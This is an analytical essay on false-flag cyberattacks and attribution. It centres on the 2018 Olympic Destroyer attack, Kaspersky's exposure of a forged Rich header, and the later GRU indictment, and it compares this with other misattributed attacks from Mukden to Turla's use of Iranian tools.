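Real investigators can sometimes prove that a clue is forged, unlike the defender in the model of Baliga and colleagues. In February 2018, hackers disrupted the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, with malware they had altered to resemble the work of the Lazarus group, which most analysts connect with North Korea. Within a month, the security company Kaspersky exposed the forgery by comparing a planted clue with the program that contained it.

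### The attack on the opening ceremony

The attackers released the malware about two hours before the opening ceremony on 9 February. According to *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, display monitors shut down, the Wi-Fi failed and the Olympic website went offline, so visitors could not print their tickets. The South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’* (2018) reports that this left some seats empty. Televisions in the main press centre also failed, according to the International Business Times. The organisers restored their systems in about 12 hours. Two days after the ceremony, they confirmed a cyberattack but refused to name a culprit.

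Kaspersky found signs of break-ins at the organisers' network, the French IT provider Atos, a software company that automated ski resorts, and two ski resort hotels. One of the hotels gave Kaspersky access to a server. The attackers had entered the hotel's network on 6 February and searched it manually for a good place to start. They chose the server that ran the ski gates and lifts, which then stopped working. The resort wasn't an official Olympic venue, but it had many guests.

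The malware was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. On each computer it collected passwords from browsers and Windows, added them to a new copy of itself, and used them to log in to other computers. One component, the wiper, spent an hour overwriting files on shared network drives. It then deleted backups and event logs, disabled Windows services and restarted the computer, which could no longer start normally.

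Each copy of the worm contained a list of passwords from the computers that earlier copies had infected. Kaspersky used these lists to trace the worm back to at least three starting points: Atos, the ski hotels and the organisers' own server. The attackers could hardly have avoided leaving this trail, because the worm needed the passwords to spread.

### Three countries under suspicion within days

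On 12 February, Mercer and Rascagneres, researchers at Cisco's security group Talos, published the first description of the malware and named it Olympic Destroyer. They had "moderate confidence" that it was the malware used in the attack. They accused nobody, but noted that some of its techniques resembled those of NotPetya and BadRabbit, two destructive attacks of 2017. The Daily Beast then reported that Talos had found characteristics pointing to Russian forces.

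Intezer, an Israeli company that specialises in finding reused code, pointed to China instead. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Warn Against Knee-Jerk Attribution of ‘Olympic Destroyer’ Attack* quotes the company's claim to have found many small code fragments "uniquely linked" to APT3, APT10 and APT12, three groups that analysts consider Chinese. Later in February, Cisco Talos examined two of these links. Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5% of its code with a tool that APT3 used to steal passwords. But APT3 had based that tool on Mimikatz, a program that anyone can download, and the makers of Olympic Destroyer could have done the same. The other link was a function for generating encryption keys that, according to Intezer, only APT10 had ever used. Talos had no such explanation for this function and left open whether the malware's author had exposed a real link by mistake.

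Recorded Future, an American threat-intelligence company, found overlaps with Lazarus malware but called them "trivial". Its report *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed*, published on 14 February 2018, named no culprit and suggested that the mixture of clues might be a false flag. The report added that the confusion could arise without one. Software can measure exactly how many bytes two programs share, but the report warned that an analyst who accepts a match of a few functions can build a coherent case against North Korea, China or Russia from the same malware.

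Talos also found two specific links to Lazarus. Olympic Destroyer checked for a file called evtchk.txt, and Bluenoroff, a branch of Lazarus, had used a file called evtchk.bat when it attacked a bank in Bangladesh. Olympic Destroyer's wiper and Bluenoroff's also both overwrote only the beginning of large files, in a way that Talos had seen nowhere else. However, BAE Systems had published both details in 2016, so anyone could have copied them.

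Kaspersky's analysts noticed that the resemblance was incomplete. Bluenoroff's wiper renamed and deleted each file after overwriting it, but Olympic Destroyer's did not. Both groups protected hidden components with a password. Lazarus used passwords of more than 30 characters and kept them out of the malware, whereas Olympic Destroyer contained its password, "123".

The clues that pointed to Russia weren't much firmer. The New York Times wrote that "digital crumbs" led to Fancy Bear, a group with ties to Russian intelligence. CrowdStrike, another security company, had seen Fancy Bear stealing passwords from international sports bodies in late 2017, but its head of intelligence said that nothing connected the group to the Olympic attack. Microsoft announced that the malware used EternalRomance, a leaked American hacking tool that also featured in BadRabbit, but withdrew the claim a couple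 of days later. Talos found that the malware loaded four data structures from public code for a related tool, EternalBlue, and never used them, which may explain the mistake. The malware's author may have planted them as a trap or left them behind after abandoning a feature.

Talos concluded that the evidence was contradictory, that somebody had planted part of it, and that none of the suspects was clearly guilty. It had only the malware to examine, and it acknowledged that intelligence agencies might know more.

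### The Rich header

The most elaborate clue was in the Rich header, a part of the file that few analysts examine. When a programmer builds a Windows program with Microsoft's tools, a tool called the linker joins the separately compiled parts into one file and writes this short record near the start. As a companion post on Securelist explains, the header lists the tools that produced the parts, the version of each tool, and how many parts came from each. If the programmer compiled three C++ files, the entry for the C++ compiler has a count of three. Microsoft has never documented the format, but outsiders have worked it out.

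On 13 February Kaspersky's analysts found that the Olympic wiper and a Bluenoroff sample had identical Rich headers. No other file known to Kaspersky, harmless or malicious, had the same one. The match looked decisive because it suggested that the same people had built both programs with the same tools. An unrelated program had almost no chance of matching by accident, so the likelihood ratio was very large, provided that nobody forged Rich headers.

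The match was also suspiciously good. A Rich header records which tools were used to build a particular program and how many of its parts came from each. Two different programs by the same author would normally share some tool versions, but the counts would seldom all be the same.

Kaspersky has given two accounts of its reaction. The companion post on Securelist says that the match felt like a false flag from the beginning. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018), a press release, says that the researchers preliminarily concluded from the match and other similarities that Lazarus was responsible, then had second thoughts because the motive and other habits didn't fit Lazarus. If the press release is right, the forgery briefly fooled the people who found it.

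The analysts tested the header by comparing its entries with the rest of the wiper. The header was typical of a program built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's development software. But the wiper referred to a Windows component, mscoree.dll, that did not exist when Microsoft released Visual Studio 6. The wiper also began with startup code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces.

Microsoft's standard linker would have recorded the 2010 tools in the header, but the header did not list them. It listed Visual Studio 6 parts that were missing from the program. Kaspersky also reconstructed the wiper's code, built it with Visual Studio 2010 and examined the resulting header.

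| Entry | Header found in the wiper | Header after Kaspersky's rebuild |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parts written in C | 11, from Visual Studio 6 | 58, from Visual Studio 2010 |
| Parts written in C++ | 3, from Visual Studio 6 | 14, from Visual Studio 2010 |
| Parts written in assembly language | 5, from an older assembler | 8, from Visual Studio 2010 |
| Imported functions | 77 | 99 |

The header did fit the Bluenoroff sample. Somebody had therefore copied it from there into the wiper.

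*Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer*, a Talos conference paper by Rascagnères and Mercer (2018), came to the same conclusion. It identifies the compiler in the copied header as Visual Studio 2003, whereas Kaspersky identifies it as Visual Studio 6. The header does contain one entry from the 2003 version, which Kaspersky attributes to newer Windows libraries. Both companies agree that the attackers used Visual Studio 2010, which means the header was forged.

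An American competitor confirmed Kaspersky's main finding, which matters because Kaspersky is a Russian company and Western governments later blamed Russia for the attack. Anyone with the two files can also repeat the comparison. The finding did not help Russia, since it removed the best evidence against North Korea.

### The copy without the forgery

Kaspersky also found a version of the wiper whose Rich header seemed genuine. Somebody uploaded it to a malware-scanning service from France, where Atos has its headquarters, at 13:46 on 9 February, the day of the attack. According to the timestamp inside the file, the attackers compiled it at 10:42, nearly two hours after they struck the ski hotels and minutes before the opening ceremony. This version shut computers down at once instead of waiting an hour.

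According to Kaspersky, the attackers wanted faster results, rushed out a new version and forgot to fake the header. The hurry is a guess, and Kaspersky acknowledges that attackers can alter timestamps. Still, this second file supports the comparison of header and program because it shows the wiper without the planted clue. It also shows a practical difficulty for forgers, who have to repeat the forgery in every version they release, even when rushed.

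### What a consistency check can catch

Investigators can test a clue when it implies something else they can check in the evidence. A Rich header implies that a program contains certain parts, so investigators can check whether those parts are there. A user name or an Arabic word in a file implies much less, so there is less to compare it with.

When investigators expose a planted clue, it becomes evidence in favour of the suspect it was meant to incriminate, unless that suspect might have planted it. Kaspersky considered whether Lazarus had faked a clumsy link to itself in order to look framed. It thought this unlikely because the plan would only have worked if analysts found the match and then proved it false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Lazarus would plant such a header in 1% of its attacks and other attackers would do so in 10% of theirs. The likelihood ratio is then 0.01 /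 0.10 = 0.1. A victim who initially put the probability of Lazarus's guilt at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, should now lower it to about 2%.

A consistency check doesn't show who planted the evidence, and it misses some kinds of planted evidence. Quarian, the Chinese malware that Turla left on its victim's computer, would have passed because it was a genuine, unaltered program. An attacker who built his program with another group's old tools would also pass, because the header would match the program, though it wouldn't be an exact copy of the group's. That would take more work than copying a few bytes, so the check at least makes forgery harder.

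The check can also give false alarms. The genuine Bluenoroff header mixes tools of different ages, which looks odd to anyone who doesn't know about the newer Windows libraries. Habits are an even weaker test. The password "123" was out of character for Lazarus, but a worm that spreads by itself has to carry its own password, so even Lazarus would have had to break its usual rule to build one.

### From anonymous officials to an indictment

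American intelligence seems to have settled on a culprit long before any government publicly named one. In the last days of the Games, anonymous US officials told reporters that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, had gained access to as many as 300 Olympic computers by early February. They said it had used North Korean internet addresses, among other tactics, to make the intrusion look North Korean. The South China Morning Post's report names the suspected unit, the GRU's Main Centre for Special Technology. But security experts could not tell whether this access had caused the failures at the ceremony.

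Kaspersky dismissed such reports as rumours because nobody could verify them. In its own report, it noted that the attackers had used NordVPN and MonoVM, as had Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group also known as Fancy Bear, but it left open whether Sofacy was responsible or someone was trying to frame it. This was weak evidence, because anyone with bitcoins can buy both services. Kaspersky's nationality is more of a concern here than with the Rich header, because how much weight to give anonymous American officials is a matter of judgement.

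On 15 October 2020, a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455, which researchers call Sandworm and track separately from Fancy Bear. The indictment, *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (US Department of Justice, 2020), alleges that two of them, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, developed parts of Olympic Destroyer, and that the conspirators deliberately imitated Lazarus malware as part of a "false flag" operation. The department announced the charges four days later in *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (US Department of Justice, 2020), which said the malware had disrupted thousands of computers. The announcement also said that the charges were only accusations and that the officers were presumed innocent.

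Britain blamed the same unit on the day of the American announcement. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) says the unit was at least 95% likely to have carried out the attack, and that the GRU tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers. It doesn't give the evidence for either claim. Moscow has repeatedly denied such allegations, according to The Business Standard's *US, Britain call out Russian hacking spree, cyberattacks against Olympics*.

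One part of the indictment fits what Kaspersky had published in 2018. Kaspersky had described an email, uploaded to a scanning service on 29 December 2017, that pretended to come from South Korea's counter-terrorism centre. It connected this email campaign to the worm because both involved similar code for controlling a victim's computer. US prosecutors allege that one of the officers, Anatoliy Kovalev, sent an email with the same false sender on 28 December. If these are the same emails, the Russian company's technical work and the US indictment together link the worm to Kovalev.

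Prosecutors also describe what individual officers researched, wrote and tested on particular days. The prosecutors probably learned this from accounts and servers rather than from the malware, since the Justice Department thanked Google, Facebook and Twitter for their help. If so, the forged header had little effect on the official case.

### Did the forgery delay the accusation?

Governments took two years and eight months to accuse Russia publicly. The forgery may have contributed to the delay, but the dates in the British statement for other attacks by the same unit don't show a pattern.

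| Attack | Date | Britain publicly blamed the GRU | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BlackEnergy, Ukrainian power grid | December 2015 | February 2020 | 50 months |
| Industroyer, Ukrainian power grid | December 2016 | February 2020 | 38 months |
| NotPetya | June 2017 | February 2018 | 8 months |
| BadRabbit | October 2017 | October 2018 | 12 months |
| Olympic Destroyer | February 2018 | October 2020 | 32 months |
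| Georgian websites | October 2019 | February 2020 | 4 months |

Britain took longer to blame the GRU for each of the two attacks on Ukraine's power grid than for Olympic Destroyer. NotPetya was also in disguise, as ordinary criminal ransomware, but Britain blamed the GRU for it after only eight months. Governments time their accusations for diplomatic and legal reasons as well as technical ones, and a criminal case against named officers needs more proof than a public statement. American officials were already blaming the GRU for Olympic Destroyer in February 2018, so doubt about the culprit probably wasn't the main cause of the delay.

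Delaying correct attribution can still help the guilty party. Talos warned that a government could deny an attack by citing researchers who had mistakenly blamed somebody else. For more than two years, Russia could point to published analyses that linked the malware to China or North Korea, while the officials accusing Russia were anonymous.

### Why attack the Olympics?

US prosecutors say in their indictment that the officers designed their campaign as revenge for a doping ban. On 5 December 2017 the International Olympic Committee had suspended Russia's Olympic committee over state-sponsored doping, so Russian athletes could not compete in Pyeongchang under their own flag.

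The suspension can't have started the operation. The same indictment puts the first preparations in early November, a month before the suspension, and Kaspersky found that the attackers had bought their control server in Argentina on 10 October. But the dispute was much older. Olympic authorities had already barred 111 Russian athletes from the 2016 Summer Games, and the GRU afterwards published stolen medical data about American athletes. The attackers may have expected the suspension, or may simply have been continuing that dispute.

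Kaspersky suggested other motives. The attackers had administrator accounts and could have done far more damage, yet the wiper didn't touch files on the computers' own drives. The attackers may have wanted to send a private signal of strength or to test a destructive worm at low risk. Or they may have planted clues as an experiment, to see which ones analysts believed. Kaspersky supported this last idea by noting that the malware didn't erase its own components, as if the attackers wanted somebody to find it.

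The British government believes the aim was almost certainly sabotage, and it credits administrators with limiting the damage by isolating the malware and replacing the affected computers. Their work could explain why the worm didn't spread further, but not why its developers built it to spare local files. The experiment theory needs more evidence, since attackers often leave components behind without wanting anyone to study them.

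### Blaming North Korea or spreading doubt

An attacker who wants to frame North Korea should plant clues that all point there, while one who only wants to cause confusion can plant clues that point to several culprits. The Rich header is the only clue that investigators have proved false, and it points to Lazarus, as do the file name, the wiping routine and the North Korean addresses that US officials described. This suggests that the attackers wanted to frame one particular culprit, and North Korea was a plausible choice because of its record of aggressive hacking.

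The argument that the attackers meant to sow confusion depends mostly on the Chinese links. If the attackers planted those links, as the British statement implies, they weakened their own case against North Korea. But the largest link came from freely available Mimikatz code, which the attackers may have used because it worked. The public evidence doesn't settle whether they meant it to point to China.

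The choice of the Rich header is also hard to interpret. Rascagnères and Mercer point out that tools that compare code usually ignore it, so the attackers risked nobody looking at it. Such an obscure clue is better suited to convincing experts, who may assume that nobody would bother to fake it, than to confusing the public. But a careful attempt to frame North Korea should have considered its motive. Kim Jong-un's sister attended the opening ceremony, which made a North Korean attack on it look improbable.

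Olympic Destroyer appears to have been a false flag rather than a framing. Russia had a reason to hide, because the doping ban made it an obvious suspect, and nothing in the public record suggests that it wanted North Korea punished.

The forged header seems to have contributed almost nothing to the public confusion. Kaspersky shared the match only with its paying customers until March, when it published the match along with proof that the header was forged. By then, researchers and journalists had already pointed to three countries based on shared code, reused techniques and a file name.

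## Other documented cases of misdirected blame

Kaspersky exposed the Olympic forgery because the planted header didn't match the file that contained it. Investigators can seldom test a clue so directly. In the nine cases below, the truth came out in other ways, if it came out at all, and in several nobody had planted false evidence.

| Case | What pointed to the wrong party | Planted? | Who got the blame, and for how long | What exposed the truth | Did anyone punish an innocent party? |
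| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mukden, 1931 | An explosion on a Japanese-owned railway in China | Yes, by Japanese officers | Chinese soldiers, in Japan's official account until 1945 | A League of Nations inquiry cast doubt; post-war testimony settled it | Yes, Japan seized Manchuria |
| Gleiwitz, 1939 | A raid on a German radio station, a broadcast in Polish and a body | Yes, by the SS | Poland, in German propaganda throughout the war | Testimony at Nuremberg in 1945 | Yes, Germany invaded Poland |
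| Lavon affair, 1954 | Existing suspicion of Egyptian militants | No | Nobody for more than about three weeks | A firebomb ignited in an agent's pocket | No |
| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Tension with Iraq and a connection through the Gulf | No | Iraq, for a few weeks | An FBI investigation | No |
| GhostNet, 2009 | Control servers in China | No sign of it | The Chinese state, perhaps rightly | Still unsettled | No |
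| TV5Monde, 2015 | Jihadist messages on the broadcaster's own pages | Yes | Islamic State, for about two months | Links to a Russian group's servers | No |
| Guccifer 2.0, 2016 | A blogger who claimed to be a lone Romanian | Yes | An invented hacker, though Russia was already under suspicion | Searches on a Moscow server, among other traces | No |
| Lazarus and the banks, about 2017 | Russian words in the malware | Probably | Apparently nobody | Mistranslations | No |
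| Turla and the Iranian tools, made public in 2019 | Iranian malware and servers | No, they were genuine | Iran, if victims trusted what they saw | British and American analysis of many victims | None on record |

In the table, only Japan and Germany punished an innocent party, and their own men had staged the attacks. A framer needs a victim who believes the planted evidence and retaliates against the wrong country, and the table contains no such case.

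### Blame without a forgery

In February 1998, hackers broke into US Air Force and Navy computers while the Clinton administration was preparing to bomb Iraq over its obstruction of UN weapons inspectors. Some of the hackers' connections ran through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, warned the president that Iraq might be behind the intrusions. By the end of the month, the FBI had searched the homes of two teenagers in California, and in March Israeli police arrested their 18-year-old mentor, Ehud Tenenbaum.

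The teenage hackers in this case, which investigators called Solar Sunrise, had routed their traffic through other people's computers to hide their location, not to incriminate Iraq. The timing made Iraq the usual suspect, and the location of a server seemed to confirm the suspicion, although server location is among the easiest evidence to fake. Anyone who wanted to frame Iraq that month would have needed to do little more than the teenagers did.

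In the GhostNet case, by contrast, the usual suspect may well have been guilty. In March 2009 Canadian researchers described a spying network of at least 1,295 infected computers in 103 countries. It had reached foreign ministries, embassies and the offices of the Dalai Lama, and most of its control servers were in China. The researchers still declined to accuse the Chinese government. Criminals or patriotic hackers could have run the network, or another state could have used Chinese servers so that suspicion would fall on China.

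Two other researchers, who had examined the Tibetan computers, did blame the Chinese state in a separate report, citing how the stolen information was used. The Dalai Lama's office had emailed an invitation to a foreign diplomat, and before it could follow up by telephone, Chinese officials contacted the diplomat's office to discourage the meeting. An outsider can rent a server in China much more easily than get Chinese officials to act on stolen emails. But this evidence doesn't identify the hackers, since freelancers could have sold the emails to the government.

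Turla, the group that left Chinese malware on a victim's computer in 2012, later used Iranian malware on a much larger scale. According to a joint advisory from the American NSA (2019) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Turla broke into computers that Iranian hackers used for their operations. It copied lists of their victims, passwords, the code needed to build their tools, and recordings of what the hackers typed.

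Turla first tested the Iranian tools on victims it already controlled through its own malware, then used them against new ones. It also searched addresses in at least 35 countries for a back door the Iranians used, and one log covers more than 3,500 addresses. On other occasions, it logged in to an Iranian group's control panel and ordered infected computers to download Turla's tools.

A consistency check like Kaspersky's would have found nothing wrong, because the tools really were Iranian and in some cases an Iranian group had apparently installed them. The agencies distinguished the two groups by comparing connections across many victims. On some computers, the malware had been installed from an address associated with Iranian hackers and later used from an address associated with Turla. A single victim with one infected machine could hardly have told the two groups apart.

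It is less clear whether Turla wanted Iran to be blamed. According to the advisory, Turla used the tools to meet its own intelligence needs, and the Iranians almost certainly didn't know it was using them. The NCSC press release *UK and US intelligence exposes Turla group attack* emphasises the disguise and says victims would have thought the attacks were Iranian, but it doesn't name a victim who accused Iran. Access to another group's victims is valuable in itself, so the disguise may have been a side benefit.

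The confusion could also have protected Iran. In November 2017 and January 2018, the NCSC published two advisories about Turla's use of two of these tools, Neuron and Nautilus. The NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019) says analysts only later determined that both were very likely Iranian. Until then, a company that found Neuron on its network and looked it up could easily have blamed Russia for an Iranian intrusion.

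### A jihadist group and a lone Romanian

On the evening of 8 April 2015, all 12 channels of the French broadcaster TV5Monde went off the air. Messages on its Facebook and Twitter pages threatened France in the name of the Cyber Caliphate, a group that claimed to belong to Islamic State (IS). Jihadists had attacked the Paris offices of the magazine Charlie Hebdo three months earlier, so many people would have suspected IS even without the messages.

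France's cybersecurity agency was more careful. It advised Yves Bigot, the broadcaster's director-general, to say only that the messages claimed to be from IS, he recalls in the BBC's *How France's TV5 was almost destroyed by 'Russian hackers'*. By 9 June, judicial officials were saying that the police were concentrating on APT28, according to *France TV cyberattack probe focusing on Russian hackers* (2015). APT28, also called Fancy Bear or Sofacy, is the Russian group that some analysts had also suspected in the Olympic case. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the Paris prosecutor's office confirmed the "Russian angle" and that Russia denied involvement.

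The first public evidence came from servers and domain names. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade report that the website where the attackers published stolen data used an IP address in a block that Sofacy had used, and that registration details linked the Cyber Caliphate's domain to other Sofacy domains. They add that the Cyber Caliphate had no history before its first attacks a few months earlier, which is unusual for hacktivists.

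This evidence didn't rule out a coincidence. The Social Media Monthly's *TV5 Monde, Russia and the CyberCaliphate* gives three explanations that the security company Trend Micro considered at the time. The Russian group and some jihadists might have broken in separately. The Russians might have passed information to the jihadists, which Trend Micro thought highly unlikely because the Russian group also spied on Islamic extremists. Or the Russians might have done everything themselves and posed as jihadists, although such a conspicuous attack would have been extremely out of character for them.

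The French agency later reconstructed the attack from about 300 gigabytes of logs and 13 terabytes of copied disks and memory. The security researcher msuiche (2017) summarises the agency's talk on this work in *Lessons from TV5Monde 2015 Hack*. The attacker first broke in on 23 January, created an administrator account in February, and spent weeks collecting passwords and checking that they still worked. The attacker then took over the computer later used for the sabotage. In this account, a single operation ran from the first break-in to the black screens, which makes two unrelated intrusions much less likely.

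The attacker also left a copy of njRAT, a program for controlling computers remotely, on that last computer but never ran it. The agency thought it was a decoy but wasn't sure why it was there. Arabic-speaking hackers often use njRAT, so it would have suited the jihadist disguise.

Governments took much longer to accuse anyone. In October 2018, the UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* listed "CyberCaliphate" among the names associated with the GRU. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of TV5 Monde* treats this as a British accusation over TV5Monde, but the British statement doesn't mention the broadcaster. France blamed the GRU on 29 April 2025, ten years after the attack, in the Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service*.

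Nobody has established why Russia would pose as IS in France. Analysts in London thought the attackers were most likely testing a weapon, according to the BBC. If the aim was to get IS punished, posing as IS made little sense, since France was already bombing the group in Iraq.

The Guccifer 2.0 persona appeared in June 2016 with documents stolen from the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the US Democratic Party. The US Department of Justice alleges that GRU officers invented it to undermine public accusations that Russia had hacked the party. Its first blog post, on 15 June, presented the author as a lone Romanian hacker. The name echoed "Guccifer", the alias under which Marcel-Lehel Lazar, a real Romanian, had published emails of the Bush family and Colin Powell in 2013 (Strategic Study India, 2018).

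The disguise was unconvincing, because the persona answered in short, faulty sentences when a journalist questioned it in Romanian a few days later. US prosecutors eventually had much better evidence. They allege that the officers used a server in Moscow between 4:19 and 4:56 on the afternoon of the first post to look up English words and phrases that then appeared in the post.

Investigators can trace an invented persona's payments and accounts even though it has no past to check, and these gave away another persona. The indictment *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2018) also covers DCLeaks, a website whose operators claimed to be "American hacktivists". They paid for the domain from a cryptocurrency account that also paid for a rented server. The email address associated with that server had been used to register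 the link-shortening account that helped trick the chairman of Clinton's campaign into giving up his password.

The accusation against Russia came first, so the Romanian story never replaced it. It didn't need to if the GRU only wanted to give doubters another explanation. Two years later, Unit 74455, the military unit that had helped to publish these documents, allegedly attacked the Olympics. Anatoliy Kovalev is a defendant in both indictments.

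### Russian that no Russian would write

In early 2017 several Polish banks found new malware on their systems. It belonged to a campaign against organisations in 31 countries, and researchers linked it to Lazarus. The security company BAE Systems examined about half a dozen samples and found Russian words in them, including some that the attackers used as commands.

A Russian speaker would have had trouble understanding the Russian commands used in bank attacks linked to Lazarus. SecurityWeek's *Russian Words Used as Decoy in Lazarus-Linked Bank Attacks* explains that whoever wrote them had apparently used an online translator and copied its pronunciation guide, which differs from the way Russians write their language in Latin letters. Some translations had also changed the meaning entirely. BAE concluded that the writers weren't native speakers and that the Russian words seemed to be a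 false flag.

The mistakes show that the author knew little Russian, but not that he was North Korean. Security Affairs reports that another security company, Group-IB, traced Lazarus to two internet addresses, one belonging to a North Korean provider and the other to a Chinese network that some sources say North Korea uses. Kaspersky Lab's *Lazarus Under the Hood* is more cautious, noting that an earlier report connected the group only to the FBI's investigation of the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, and that an NSA official's later comments added no new evidence.

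Foreign words can also get into malware by accident. Recorded Future's *North Korea Targeted South Korean Cryptocurrency Users and Exchange in Late 2017* describes a later Lazarus campaign whose code contained three Chinese words, one of which didn't fit its purpose. Recorded Future considered that the words might be another false flag, that a Chinese supplier might have written the code, or that the developer might know some Chinese.

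### The 2016 taxonomy

Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade sort their examples under four headings: language, tasking, hacktivism and blame shifting. They wrote the paper in February 2016, according to Securelist's *Wave your false flags!*, so it predates Guccifer 2.0.

The hacking group Cloud Atlas left Arabic and Hindi text in its malware, which could mislead investigators about the language its members spoke. It also connected through hijacked home routers, mostly in South Korea. When it noticed researchers running its malware to see what would follow, it apparently sent them an unrelated program that looked Chinese.

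Analysts try to infer an attack's tasking, meaning who ordered it and why, from its victims. A group called Wild Neutron attacked law firms, investment firms, Bitcoin companies and a jihadist forum, but apparently no governments or diplomats. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade suggest that it worked for several clients. A mercenary group can leave a confusing pattern of victims without trying to mislead anyone.

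The paper's hacktivism heading covers attackers who hide behind an invented group of activists. Lazarus did this badly, creating a new name for almost every attack, such as the "Guardians of Peace" for the one on Sony. Each group vanished afterwards, leaving nobody to trace or question, so attention soon returned to the obvious suspect. According to the paper, Sofacy did better with groups that stayed active for months, including CyberBerkut, which posed as Ukrainian separatists, and the Cyber Caliphate. Guccifer 2.0 later avoided the problem of having no past by taking the name of an earlier hacker, Guccifer.

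In blame shifting, the attacker points to another state's hackers rather than to amateurs. The makers of Duqu 2.0, an elaborate spying program, put the text "ugly.gorilla" in one component. This was the nickname of a Chinese officer whom the United States had indicted in 2014. Nobody who knew the field would have been fooled by this clue, but it might have misled a response team that searched for the text online.

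Another group, TigerMilk, attacked Peruvian institutions in 2015 with malware that carried the same stolen digital certificate as Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. The certificate had expired in 2010, so it could no longer help the malware get past security controls. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade therefore infer that its only purpose was to incriminate Stuxnet's makers, though they couldn't explain how TigerMilk got it. Checking whether a clue helps the attacker is a good test when the clue is a working part of the malware.

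Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade's last hacktivist example is weaker. The Yemen Cyber Army stole documents from the Saudi foreign ministry in 2015, and many researchers thought Iran was behind it. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade suggest Sofacy instead, because Russia had reasons to harm Saudi Arabia and the Yemen Cyber Army used an email provider, a name-server company and a block of addresses that Sofacy favored. They admit that this isn't proof. Anyone who had read about Sofacy could have made the same choices, so the theory depends on the kind of evidence they warn readers not to trust.

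The four headings group cases by what the attacker manipulates, not by the attacker's goal. Turla's use of Iranian tools fits none of them well, because it changed who seemed responsible without any false text, invented group or planted clue.

### Staged attacks before computers

On 18 September 1931, Japanese officers set off a small explosion beside a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, in north-eastern China. They blamed Chinese soldiers, and the Japanese army began to occupy Manchuria. The damage was so slight that a train passed over the spot soon afterwards. A League of Nations commission reported a year later that the Japanese operations that night were not legitimate self-defence, but Japan left the League and kept Manchuria until 1945.

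Germany faked a Polish attack on a radio station at Gleiwitz, near the Polish border, on 31 August 1939. SS men posing as Poles seized the station, broadcast a short message in Polish and left behind the body of a man the police had arrested the day before. Germany invaded Poland the next morning. Hitler had told his generals a week earlier that he would supply a pretext and that it didn't matter whether anyone believed it.

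These two frame-ups differ from those in the game-theory models, where the framer has to deceive whoever will do the punishing. The Japanese army and the German government were going to do the punishing themselves. They needed an excuse to give their own public and foreign governments, and a poor forgery was enough for that.

The Lavon affair of 1954 is closer to the models. Israeli military intelligence had a group of Egyptian Jews set fire to a post office and to American libraries in Egypt. It hoped that Britain and the United States would blame local militants or communists and conclude that Egypt was unstable, and that Britain would keep its troops at the Suez Canal. The agents planted no evidence against anyone in particular and relied on existing suspicion.

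The plan failed in 1954 when a firebomb caught fire in an agent's pocket outside a cinema in Alexandria. Britain agreed to leave Suez that same year. Egypt arrested the group and hanged two of its members, while Israel publicly denied the charges and didn't honour the survivors until 2005. If the device had worked properly, historians might still attribute the fires to unidentified Egyptian extremists.

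### Why the record has no success rate

The Cipher Brief points out that the known false flags are only those that somebody saw through. Nobody can therefore calculate from them how often the method works. Suppose investigators have exposed ten. If attackers have carried out 20 in all, half have escaped exposure; if they have carried out 100, 90% have.

The number of failures is uncertain too. An intelligence agency that sees through a forgery may keep quiet to protect its sources, or because its government doesn't want to confront the real attacker. The failure then doesn't appear in the record either. Some cases may also be in the record by mistake. The Yemen Cyber Army, for example, wouldn't belong there if it really was an Iranian front.

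The same bias affects estimates of how long blame was misplaced. IS was under suspicion for about two months after the TV5Monde attack, but that figure can't be taken as typical, because a frame that people still believe has no end date to measure. The exposed cases probably also make forgers look clumsier than they are. BAE caught an author who relied on an online translator, and would have had less evidence if he had asked a Russian speaker for help.

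These cases show that certain methods exist and how some of them failed, but not whether false flags usually work or fail.

### Do capable states see through it in the end?

Officials often argue that planted clues don't fool a determined investigator for long. When the NCSC exposed Turla's use of Iranian tools, its director of operations, Paul Chichester, said that even when attackers mask their identity, "our capabilities will ultimately identify them". His claim is credible because a large intelligence agency can intercept communications, break into the attackers' systems and compare hundreds of victims, and a forger would have to fake the evidence from all of these sources at once.

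Several cases fit the claim. The French agency distrusted the jihadist messages early on, and investigators were pursuing a Russian link within two months. The FBI cleared Iraq of the 1998 intrusions within weeks. Prosecutors could describe what GRU officers searched for online in the hours before Guccifer 2.0's first post. The British connected Turla with Neuron and Nautilus in 2017, and needed longer only to find out who had made the two tools.

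But these cases are in the record because somebody identified the culprit, so they would look much the same whether capable states solve 95% of such cases or 30%. Chichester's claim also can't be proved wrong by any case, because it has no deadline, and an agency that hasn't yet seen through a forgery may still do so next year.

A fairer test would use attacks whose perpetrators became known independently of any investigation, for example through a defector or captured archives, and compare those perpetrators with whoever the victims blamed at the time. Gleiwitz partly meets this standard because an SS officer confessed after Germany's defeat, but the country that made the accusation had staged the attack. None of the cyber cases in the table meets the standard.

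Turla's victims in the Middle East included universities and scientific organisations, and they had to rely on what the British and US governments chose to publish. The claim also applies to states with large intelligence services, which may have to act before their investigators finish. In February 1998, US officials suspected Iraq of the hacking while the United States was deciding whether to bomb it. The UN secretary-general reached an agreement with Baghdad on 23 February, and the FBI searched the Californian teenagers' homes two days later.

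## Experiments on imitating attackers and judging who is guilty

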